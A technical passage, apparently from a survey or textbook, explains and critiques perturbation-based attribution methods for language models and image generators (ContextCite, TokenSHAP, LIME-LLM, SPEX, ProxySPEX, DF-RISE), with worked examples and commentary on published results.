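*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains how a language model used the documents it received, and reduces the number of runs by assuming that only a few sentences matter. In each run, it removes each sentence with probability one half and records the probability p that the model assigns to the original answer. It then fits a linear surrogate to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, rather than to p, which must stay between 0 and 1.

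In one ContextCite example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method used 32 masks. Ordinary least squares could not determine 98 scores from 32 outputs, because infinitely many sets of scores would fit them perfectly. ContextCite instead uses the lasso, which favours solutions with few non-zero scores. The answer depended mainly on two sentences. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, so the linear surrogate fitted well.

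To test the assumption that only a few sentences influence an answer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. On news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, the number of relevant sentences was often small even in long contexts. When fitted to only a few masks, the lasso also predicted the effects of new masks more accurately than ordinary least squares. But if an answer draws a little from every paragraph, the lasso may set many small but real influences to zero.

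ContextCite can explain one statement in an answer by holding the earlier text fixed, as in Nguyen's prompt-conditioned setting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that cause a statement from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the statement, but ContextCite should identify the misread one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the scores helped a model check its own statements, and that answers improved when the model received only the highest-scoring sentences. The scores also consistently exposed text an attacker had planted in the context to control the answer.

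ContextCite removes half of the sentences at a time, while C-LIME removes very few. This difference matters when a document states the same fact twice and either statement is enough to support the answer. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, because the other one always remains. With 40 sentences and at most three removals, C-LIME would remove both in no more than one or two of 400 masks on average, so it would also give them scores near zero. ContextCite removes both in a quarter of its masks and should divide the credit between them, but its masked documents are much less like the original.

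### TokenSHAP and the missing weights

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores each token of a prompt using only the model's text output. The method creates every version of the prompt with one token missing, adds a random sample of other token combinations, and generates a response to each. It then compares each response with the original response using TF-IDF similarity, which depends on the words they share. A token's score is the average similarity for combinations that contain it minus the average for combinations that do not.

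Horovicz and Goldshmidt present these scores as estimates of Shapley values, but their calculation omits the Shapley weights. The Shapley formula gives each size of combination the same total weight. Plain averages weight every combination equally, so in a long prompt they mostly reflect combinations with about half of the tokens, which are the vast majority. For the film review, plain averages over all eight masks would give the same scores as LIME with equal weights, not the Shapley values. Game theorists call the plain average over all combinations the Banzhaf value. It is a legitimate measure, but its scores do not generally add up to the output, and sampling more combinations does not turn it into the Shapley value.

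Using only the combinations with one token missing causes a worse distortion. In the review, the output is −1 without "never", −1 without "fails" and 1 without "impress". The score of "impress" is then the average of −1 and −1, minus 1, which is −2. Yet adding "impress" to the rest of the review raises the output from 1 to 3. With only these combinations, the scores always add up to zero, so some tokens get negative scores even if every token raises the output. The tokens still rank in the same order as in leave-one-out.

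As written, the published pseudocode adds no random combinations to these, because one line takes a minimum where the description in the text requires a maximum.

The method tests a fixed share of all possible token combinations, chosen at random, which makes it impractical for long prompts. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's accuracy test, random combinations improved on the one-token removals only when the share reached about 40 percent. A 20-token prompt would then require more than 400,000 model runs.

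Another test measured whether random words inserted into prompts received lower scores than the real words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 was asked to score the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 suggests that much of TokenSHAP's 0.033 could be noise. The test also sets a low standard, since a useful method must do more than recognise words that do not belong in the prompt.

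### Other surrogates for language models

In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) keep LIME's weighted linear surrogate but change how it measures distance. They make small edits to the prompt and weight each edited version by its Word Mover's Distance from the original. This distance measures how far the words of one text would have to move to become the words of the other, in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" therefore counts as a smaller change than replacing it with "banana". They measure the change in the output with a related distance, the Wasserstein distance.

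Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, and reported stable scores that agree with human judgement. However, a distance is never negative, so a high score shows that a word changed the output but not in which direction. The method still needs the language model to answer every edited prompt.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores each token of a document together with a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored tokens with the most similar preceding text and takes a vote among them on what the next token should be. It can calculate exact Shapley values for this vote in a reasonable time, without masking any of the prompt. Despite the similar name, the method has little in common with TokenSHAP.

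The values are exact for the vote but not for the language model. Under the method's formula, a document token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. This works for names, dates and numbers that the model copies, and Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11 to 23 percent in finding the evidence for such details. But in the translation example from the previous section, "black" could not get a positive score for "noir".

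A 2026 method does most of the computation in advance. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains one network on a language model's past prompts and responses to distinguish genuine pairs from mismatched ones. It then uses this network to train a smaller one to select the prompt sentences that fit a given response sentence, leaving those that fit it badly. Once trained, the smaller network explains a new response in a single pass, with no calls to the language model.

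The paper describes its attributions as observational, not causal. A prompt sentence may fit a response well because both concern the same subject, even if the response would have been the same without it. Training can include occasional calls to the model with masked prompts, which provide some evidence of how it responds when sentences are missing. For an important decision, an analyst could use the network to find sentences that are likely to matter, then remove them from the real prompt to see whether the response changes.

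### What masking does to language

Every method that runs the model on masked prompts depends on the model giving meaningful responses to them. Removing whole sentences usually leaves readable text, but removing words at random can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". Few such inputs appear in the training data, so the model's response may reflect the broken wording instead of the importance of the missing words.

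Removing words from a prompt can also change the task a generative model performs. If a mask removes "Translate" from "Translate 'The dog is black' into French", the output may be a comment on the dog or a question about what the user wants. Any scalarizer that compares texts will then measure a large change. "Translate" gets a high score, which is reasonable, but the change of task also hides the influence of "black" under every mask that removes both words. Refusals have a similar effect, because once the output is a refusal, removing more words makes little difference.

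A refusal to answer a masked prompt can show that the removed text matters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a passage about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, the model responds that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity to its original answer falls to 0.01. The drop correctly reflects the sentence's importance, because the model still follows the task and lacks only a fact. A confused response could score just as low, so it is worth reading some of the responses to masked prompts.

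MExGen reduces the problem by removing only a few features at a time and leaving the question and instructions in place. In tests, filling the gaps with words predicted by the language model BERT had no measurable benefit over deleting the text.

### Fluent replacements

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) uses a more capable language model to fill the gaps. For each mask, Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps the unmasked words unchanged and replaces the others to produce one fluent text. Half of the replacements should preserve the classifier's original label, and the other half should change it. The method then fits a linear surrogate to just 20 such texts, all written in a single call.

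Tests of the method used BERT classifiers for film-review sentiment, hateful language and ungrammatical sentences, with 50 short texts for each. The scores measure agreement with the words people marked as important. A score of 1 means every marked word ranks above every unmarked one, and random rankings average 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hateful language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
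| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column. Mihaila and colleagues argue that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar, but LIME should then score about 0.5, not 0.255. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 1 − 0.255 = 0.745 for grammar and 0.664 for hateful language, both higher than LIME-LLM's results. LIME's scores therefore contained information about the marked words, and the low figures may come from how the comparison treated positive and negative scores.

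Agreement with people measures how plausible an explanation is. LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. If people and the model that writes the replacements treat the same words as important, the explanations may agree with people even where the classifier relies on something else.

A more basic objection is that a replacement adds content of its own. If "manages" replaces "fails" in the film review, the text becomes "Her acting never manages to impress". The output may change both because "fails" is gone and because "manages" has been added, but the surrogate attributes the whole change to "fails". Mihaila and colleagues raise a version of this objection against LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases the whole text and so changes wording, grammar and tone together. Keeping the unmasked words fixed limits the problem to the masked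 positions but does not remove it. Replacements chosen to change the label make it worse, because they are meant to have a strong effect.

Replacements can also change the text too little. If "France" is masked in "Paris, the capital of France", a model asked to fill the gap will probably write "France" again, so the replacement doesn't show how much the word influences the output. Conditional removal can restore the original word in the same way. LIME-LLM's instructions forbid synonyms for important words when the aim is to change the label, but this kind of instruction makes the baseline less natural.

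The results may not carry over to long prompts, because Mihaila and colleagues did not test long documents or generative models. Writing 20 fluent versions of a 1,000-token prompt would itself produce about 20,000 output tokens, which costs a modest 30 cents at the price used above. A bigger concern is that 20 versions may be too few to estimate the influence of hundreds of features.

### Training a model on masked text

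Developers can train a model to handle masked prompts instead of making those prompts look natural. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should meet two conditions. Its scores must predict what happens when the input changes, and the changes must be of a kind included in the model's training. They argue that SHAP usually fails the second condition because its common baselines are unlike the inputs used in training.

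Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a special mask token replaces some of the words, sometimes few and sometimes many, and the model learns to restore them. The mask token therefore comes to represent missing information and can serve as a baseline. Most language models have no such baseline because they learn only to predict the next token.

Steerling-8B also has other features designed for interpretability. Its average benchmark results are within about 10 percent of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the loss in capability seems tolerable. But the approach requires control over training, so it cannot help users explain an existing commercial model.

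Madsen and colleagues use the mask token as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, not for SHAP or LIME. This weakens their argument, because Integrated Gradients also evaluates points partway between the mask token and the real word, while the model was trained only on the two ends. SHAP and LIME replace whole tokens, so they would stay closer to what the model has seen. Madsen and colleagues measure the interpretability of the model's internal concepts and do not test whether a trained baseline makes input scores more accurate.

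A score can be ambiguous even when the baseline perfectly matches the kind of text the model was trained on. A model trained to restore missing words can infer "France" from "Paris, the capital of", so masking "France" may barely change its answer. The low score would correctly reflect how little information the word adds to the rest of the prompt, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model used the word when it was there.

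## Interactions between words that single scores cannot show

The low score of "France" in "Paris, the capital of France" and the changing effect of "never" in the film review both come from interactions between words. An additive explanation has no term for an interaction, so it must divide the interaction's effect among individual features.

### Separate and joint effects

A word's separate effect is the change in output when that word alone is added to the empty review. The joint effect of two words is the value of the pair minus their separate effects. For "never" and "fails", this is 1 − (−1) − (−2) = 4. The joint effect of all three words is the full review's value minus the three separate effects and the three pair effects. Mathematicians call this decomposition the Möbius transform.

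| Words | Effect | Equal share for each word |
|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| impress | 2 | 2 |
| never + fails | 4 | 2 |
| never + impress | −2 | −1 |
| fails + impress | −1 | −0.5 |
| all three | 3 | 1 |

These seven effects reproduce all eight values exactly. The Shapley value keeps only each word's total, because it divides every joint effect equally among its members, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, explain:

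- never: −1 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 1
- fails: −2 + 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5
- impress: 2 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

Averaging over the six orders gave these same scores. A model with no interactions, in which the three words add 1, 0.5 and 1.5, would also have them. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore point out that one cannot tell from individual Shapley values whether a model uses interactions. Even a word that scores zero can be part of one. If the full review had a value of 0 instead of 3, the three-way effect would vanish and "never" would score −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, despite its large joint effect with "fails".

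### Exact scores that predict worse than the average

The loss becomes visible when the three scores are used to predict the output for every mask.

| Words kept | Model, v(S) | Sum of Shapley values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| fails | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| impress | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| never, fails | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| never, impress | −1 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
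| fails, impress | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 3 | 0 |

These errors are behind the R² of about −0.53 mentioned earlier. More sampling would not raise it, because the scores are exact.

The result has two causes. Efficiency requires the formula to match the model on the empty and full reviews, which makes its average prediction 1.5, compared with the model's average of 0.125. Lowering every prediction by the difference would raise R² to 0.19. Almost all the remaining error comes from the additive form, since LIME's equal-weight regression, the best additive fit to these masks, reached an R² of only 0.21.

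### The same misfit in language models

Kang and colleagues measured R² on random masks for three kinds of text. They used a DistilBERT classifier for film reviews and the generative model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting details in a paragraph. For both sets of questions, the value function was based on the probability of the original answer. The researchers' own method, SPEX, fits a surrogate that includes interactions.

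| Data | Number of features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

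Kang and colleagues report that SPEX outperforms single-feature methods by up to 20 percent for large inputs. In these rows, its lead over LIME ranges from 0.05 to 0.49.

The scores in the SHAP column are KernelSHAP estimates, so they need more careful interpretation. For the shortest inputs, the number of model runs was close to or above the number of possible masks, so sampling error should be small, and the −1.09 on short HotpotQA inputs is probably a real misfit, like the one in the review. For the longest film reviews, KernelSHAP used only about 20 to 40 masks per word, and estimation error may account for part of the −17.31.

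Length also makes the test harder for SHAP. Random masks of a long text nearly always keep about half of the words, but SHAP's efficiency property makes the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty texts. If half-masked reviews score far from the midpoint between those two outputs, SHAP's predictions are all wrong by a similar amount. SHAP can therefore get a low R² on this test even if its scores rank words well. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) nevertheless cite SHAP's negative R² values as a reason to use the lasso as their single-feature baseline.

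### Interaction indices

An interaction index scores groups of features as well as single ones. The analyst chooses the largest group size, called the order. With order 2, the review gets three word scores and three pair scores, so the three-way effect has no score of its own. Published indices differ in which scores include it.

The Shapley–Taylor index leaves the words' separate effects unchanged and divides the three-way effect among the pairs. Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, introduced, adds pair terms to KernelSHAP's weighted regression and keeps its two constraints. Applied to the review, the two indices give:

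| Term | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | −1.5 |
| fails | −2 | −2.5 |
| impress | 2 | 1.5 |
| never + fails | 5 | 5.5 |
| never + impress | −1 | −0.5 |
| fails + impress | 0 | 0.5 |
| **R² over the eight masks** | **0.86** | **0.93** |

Adding three numbers turns a formula that was worse than a constant into a good one. Both indices show that "never" and "fails" interact. They differ on "fails" and "impress" because that pair's joint effect is −1 without "never" and 2 with it. Averaging over contexts hides this dependence for pairs, as it did for single words.

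Tsai and colleagues show that the usual Shapley axioms, when extended to groups, no longer determine a unique index. They obtain a unique index by also requiring the scores to be the best fit under some weighting of the masks. They criticise Shapley–Taylor for ignoring larger contexts when it scores the smaller groups.

According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), a negative interaction can also mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. In the review, "never" and "impress" have an interaction of −2 because "impress" adds nothing once "never" is present. Two synonymous words of praise that score 2 separately and 2 together would also have an interaction of −2.

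The main practical obstacle is the number of groups. For n features, there are n(n + 1)/2 terms up to order 2 and n(n² + 5)/6 up to order 3, by the formulas in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025). With 20 features, that is 210 and 1,350 terms. With 100 features, there are 5,050 terms up to order 2, 166,750 up to order 3, and about 79 million up to order 5. Kang and colleagues say methods that list every group are practical up to about 20 features. The limit depends on the order. In their tests on film reviews, they could compute second-order indices for up to 63 words but fourth-order indices for only up to 15.

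### How SPEX searches without listing

SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for them directly. It writes the value function as a Fourier transform, a sum with one coefficient for each group of features. The sum adds a group's term when the mask keeps an even number of the group's features and subtracts it when the mask keeps an odd number.

The review shows why this can require few coefficients. Its largest coefficient, 1.375, belongs to the pair "never" and "fails". Combined with the average output of 0.125, it gives a prediction of 1.5 when the mask keeps both words or neither, and −1.25 when it keeps only one. This coefficient alone gives an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.21 for the best three single-word scores.

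To find such coefficients in a long text, SPEX proceeds in four steps:

1. It runs the model on a structured batch of masks, 256 in the main experiments. Transforming the outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the batch with some features flipped from kept to removed or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped features. If flipping "never" or "fails" reverses a total but flipping "impress" does not, the coefficient belongs to "never" and "fails".
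3. Flipping one feature at a time would take as many repeats as there are features. SPEX instead chooses the flips with an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. The number of repeats then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the totals, which can expose others, and continues until it finds no more.

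With three different batches and 41 versions of each, an input of 93 to 215 features takes 31,488 model runs. Butler and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000 runs for 100 features and interactions among up to five features. At the illustrative prices in the previous section, 20,000 runs on a 1,000-token prompt would cost about $42 with a log-probability scalarizer.

### Boosted trees instead of a code

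ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs. It draws ordinary random masks, records the model's outputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to them. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees built in series, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest.

Trees suit this task if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that an important group usually contains smaller important groups. A tree splits on one feature and then on another within each branch, so it builds large groups out of smaller ones. Butler and colleagues checked for this hierarchy on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and counted how often the groups with one member fewer also had some of the largest coefficients. The average was above 80 percent. The tasks used the film-review classifier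 and CLIP, a model that scores how well captions match images, so neither involved generated text.

The main comparison covered film reviews of 256 to 512 words, the question sets DROP and HotpotQA, and pictures with captions. The Llama model given for the two question sets differs between the main text and the appendix. ProxySPEX was on average about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than the lasso, the regression behind ContextCite's linear surrogate. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks grew, even after the lasso had stopped. The numbers of masks tested were small, and SPEX itself was competitive with the lasso only at the upper end of that range.

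Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees can miss interactions that are not hierarchical. The interaction between "never" and "fails" in the review is close to this case, because its coefficient is 1.375 while the words' individual coefficients are only −0.375 and −0.125. In a text with hundreds of words, a tree that chooses one word at a time would be unlikely to split on either.

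Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) object in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but can use sampling to correct for what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The correction is most useful below 30 features. For larger inputs, it requires far more than n^(k−1) masks, where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For groups of up to three among 100 features, that is far more than 10,000 masks. Thies and colleagues therefore usually recommend the uncorrected version for long prompts, which, like ProxySPEX, reports the interactions of the trees.

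### How few and how small the interactions are

SPEX and ProxySPEX both assume that few interactions matter and that each involves few features. The results support this better for short film reviews, where SPEX explains nearly all of the variation, than for DROP, where it explains only about half to two thirds. The rest may come from many small effects, interactions among larger groups of features, or effects that SPEX had too few masks to find.

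Evidence from other models is also mixed. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* cites Bordt and von Luxburg for the view that higher-order interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions. But Bordt and von Luxburg report large differences between models, including a random forest that relied on very high-order interactions. They also found that a seven-way interaction was easy to detect but would take an impractical number of samples to measure precisely.

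Even a faithful surrogate may be hard to read, mainly because each coefficient applies to a group of inputs, and its contribution changes sign each time a member of the group is removed. Converting the coefficients into separate and joint effects makes their meaning clearer but adds more numbers, since one coefficient for five words contributes to the effects of all 32 subsets of those words. Length is a smaller problem. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the surrogate's accuracy on film reviews and captioned pictures, which is fewer than the number of words in many of the reviews. They acknowledge that interactions are harder to parse than single scores.

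A user does not have to read the whole list, because software can search the surrogate for the features whose joint removal should change the output most. On the four datasets, removing the features selected this way with ProxySPEX changed the model's output over 20 percent more than removing those selected with the lasso.

A single large interaction can also suggest an experiment. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The correct answer was that there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave it only about 8 percent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever".

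*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This fits the idea that the words together trigger recall of the original dilemma. But the paper does not report replacing only "pulling" and "lever", which would show whether all four words had to change.

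## Attribution for image generators

LIME and SHAP explain one of the few numbers an image classifier outputs by removing patches of the input picture. An image generator produces a whole picture from a short prompt. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, that picture contains more than three million numbers, and none of them is an obvious choice for v(S). The features also differ, and can be the words of the prompt, the regions of a picture, or the denoising steps.

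The starting noise is an extra input that software produces from a number called the seed. The same prompt and seed normally give the same picture, but changing the seed changes the picture.

As with text, the analyst needs a scalarizer. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, lists two measures that could serve as one. LPIPS measures how similar two images look, and CLIP alignment measures how well an image matches a text. But many users want to know which part of the image a word affected. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, defines explainability for these models as identifying which parts of an image specific words influence most. Identifying them requires a separate score for each pair of word and image region.

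### One prompt and four seeds

Suppose a user enters "a red cube on a blue sphere" and wants to know what "red" contributed. In this made-up example, the full prompt produces a correct picture with each of four seeds. The table describes the pictures produced when "red" is removed from the prompt. Similarity, from 0 to 1, compares each picture with the full-prompt picture from the same seed.

| Seed | Colour of the cube | Position of the cube | Similarity |
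|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey | on the sphere | 0.90 |
| 2 | blue | on the sphere | 0.85 |
| 3 | grey | beside the sphere | 0.60 |
| 4 | red | on the sphere | 0.97 |

Removing "red" lowers the similarity by 0.10 for seed 1 and by 0.40 for seed 3. The cube turns grey both times, but with seed 3 it also moves, and the similarity score combines both changes. Two narrower scalarizers measure them separately. The first is 1 if the cube is red, the second is 1 if the cube is on the sphere, and each is 0 otherwise. Removing "red" lowers the average of the first over the four seeds from 1 to 0.25 and that of the second from 1 to 0.75, so the word scores 0.75 for colour and 0.25 for composition.

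With a fixed seed, the score describes one picture. For seed 4, "red" scores 0 for colour because the model would have made that cube red without the word. The average across seeds, 0.75, describes what the word tends to do in this prompt, which is more useful for choosing the wording than for explaining a particular picture.

Using a new seed for every masked prompt causes a different problem, because the seed alone changes the picture. If two pictures made from the full prompt with different seeds have an average similarity of 0.55, removing a word that the model ignores would appear to lower the similarity from 1 to 0.55. Averaging over more seeds would not remove this drop, because no picture can be more similar to the original than the original itself. LIME's regression would absorb most of the drop into its intercept, since all masked prompts share it, but the changing seeds would still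 add noise to the scores.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) avoid this problem by keeping the seed fixed while they remove one word at a time from prompts for Stable Diffusion. Their score measures the change in the model's internal attention, not in the picture.

Changing the prompt can change the composition even when the seed is fixed, as seed 3 shows, because the prompt affects even the first denoising steps. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that preserves the layout by modifying the model's attention while the text changes. An analyst could use it to examine the effect of "red" within a given layout. Like fixing the generated prefix of a text, this narrows the question and leaves out any influence that "red" had on the layout itself.

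### Deleting words from an editing instruction

Image-editing models take a picture and an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) explains these models with a weighted linear surrogate like LIME's. The features are the words of the instruction, and the source picture stays the same. Each mask deletes some of the words, and the model generates a new edit from the rest. DINOv2, a separate image model, converts this edit and the one made from the full instruction into lists of numbers, and the Wasserstein distance between the lists is the scalarizer.

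Dehghani and colleagues marked the words they considered important and tested whether the method ranked them above the rest. Random rankings score 0.5 on average, as in the tests of LIME-LLM. They used ten instructions on one picture and one instruction on ten pictures, with 30 masks each. The last column gives the surrogate's R² for the snow instruction with 64 masks.

| Editing model | Ten instructions | Ten pictures | R² |
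|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The middle columns measure plausibility. Dehghani and colleagues attribute the low R² for Diffusers-Inpaint to the model's poor performance. If that model largely ignores the instruction, a faithful explanation should not highlight "snowing", and the low agreement may not be due to a flaw in the explainer.

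R² for Instruct-Pix2Pix fell from 0.78 with 32 masks to 0.51 with 256. The seven-word instruction has only 128 possible masks, so 256 draws could cover most of them. That makes 0.51 probably the best guide to how well the additive formula fits, and at that value the formula leaves about half of the variation unexplained. For Img2Img-Turbo, R² varied between 0.39 and 0.62 without a clear trend.

The explanations were equally stable for all three models. After the researchers added "###" to the end of each instruction, the explanations had an average Jaccard index of 0.85, even for the model whose R² was close to zero. The paper does not specify whether the noise seed was fixed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the words from that of the noise.

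LIME took about 17 minutes and SMILE about 20 to explain one edit by Instruct-Pix2Pix using 60 masks. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) later combined the image method with its counterpart for language models under the name gSMILE. Its image experiments again used Instruct-Pix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo.

### Shapley values for prompt words

For a short prompt, an analyst can compute Shapley values exactly. Suppose the features are "red" and "blue", and the scalarizer is the share of seeds for which the cube is red. For a model that sometimes confuses the two colours, the values might be:

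| Prompt | Share of red cubes |
|---|---|
| a cube on a sphere | 0.10 |
| a red cube on a sphere | 0.90 |
| a cube on a blue sphere | 0.05 |
| a red cube on a blue sphere | 0.70 |

"Red" adds 0.80 if it comes first and 0.65 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.725. "Blue" subtracts 0.05 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.125. The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the full prompt and the prompt without colours. The value for "blue" is negative because the word sometimes spoils the colour of the cube.

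Adding "cube" and "sphere" as features would bring the number of masks to 16. With 20 seeds per mask, that would mean 320 pictures, or about an hour and a half at the 17 seconds per picture that LIME took for Instruct-Pix2Pix. The value function is a harder problem, because a prompt without "cube" may produce a picture with no cube, and then there is no cube colour to judge.

Little published evidence supports Shapley scores for prompt words. The thesis *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* introduces one such method, DiffuSAGE, and tests it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reports that DiffuSAGE did 12.4 percent better than DF-RISE and DF-CAM on an insertion test and 9.1 percent better on a deletion test. Those two methods score regions of an unfinished image, so the comparison shows little about how well DiffuSAGE ranks words.

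*Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) uses a simpler method, inspired by leave-one-out, to measure each word's influence on bias in the pictures. The method keeps the altered prompts coherent instead of leaving gaps. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Bias shows up as a pattern over many pictures, so measuring it requires several seeds.

Other work on image generators uses Shapley values to credit people instead of words. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) treats contributors to the training data, such as artists, as the players and divides credit among them for what the model can do. A painter could score highly without being named in the user's prompt.

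### Masking the unfinished picture

Park, Ju and Lee (2024), in *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process*, examine single denoising steps. At each step, the network receives the unfinished image in a compressed form and predicts the noise to remove. Their method DF-RISE scores the positions of this unfinished image:

1. Set randomly chosen positions to zero.
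2. Let the network predict the noise for the masked and the unmasked version.
3. Measure how similar the two predictions are.
4. Add up many masks, each weighted by its similarity, and rescale the total to run from 0 to 1.

A position gets a high score if the prediction changes little whenever the mask keeps it. The scalarizer is the structure term of SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity:

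s(a, b) = (σ_ab + C) / (σ_a σ_b + C)

Here σ_ab is the covariance of the two predictions, σ_a and σ_b are their standard deviations, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula is close to an ordinary correlation, so it does not depend on overall brightness or contrast.

DF-CAM, the second method, needs access to the network. It weights a layer's activations by their gradients and keeps the positive part to map the regions that contribute to the output.

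Park and colleagues compared both methods with LIME on a latent diffusion model, using 1,000 captions as prompts and 30 denoising steps. They deleted the highest-scored pixels first and measured the resulting difference with FID, which is larger for less similar images. A good map should make the difference rise quickly under deletion and fall quickly when the pixels return. High values are therefore better for deletion and low values for insertion. (The table in the paper marks these directions in its headings, although its caption reverses them.)

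| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.655 | 0.641 |
| LIME | 0.595 | 0.693 |
| DF-RISE | 0.804 | 0.593 |
| DF-CAM | 0.701 | 0.553 |

LIME did worse than random on both tests. Park and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on super-pixels, the patches into which it divides an image, since its maps can only be as good as that division. An unfinished image full of noise has few natural patches.

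DF-RISE's result depends heavily on the scalarizer. When Park and colleagues replaced the structure term with cosine similarity, contrast or FID, the deletion score fell to between 0.605 and 0.625, below random. Random masking alone therefore does not explain DF-RISE's advantage over LIME.

A DF-RISE map shows only which parts of the unfinished image the network used to predict the noise at one step. It does not show which words put a cube in the final picture. Setting positions to zero is also a problem, because a network trained on noisy images rarely receives exact zeros.

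### Which steps decide the picture

The DF-RISE maps show the usual order, with structure appearing before detail. In one example, the head of a horse comes first. To test the role of the steps, Park and colleagues kept the total at 30 but concentrated them early or late in the process. On 50 prompts, a relevance score for the relation between the objects, such as "riding", was 3.04 with early steps, 2.99 with even spacing and 2.40 with late steps. These differences are small, the paper gives no margins of error for them, and changing the schedule alters the whole process.

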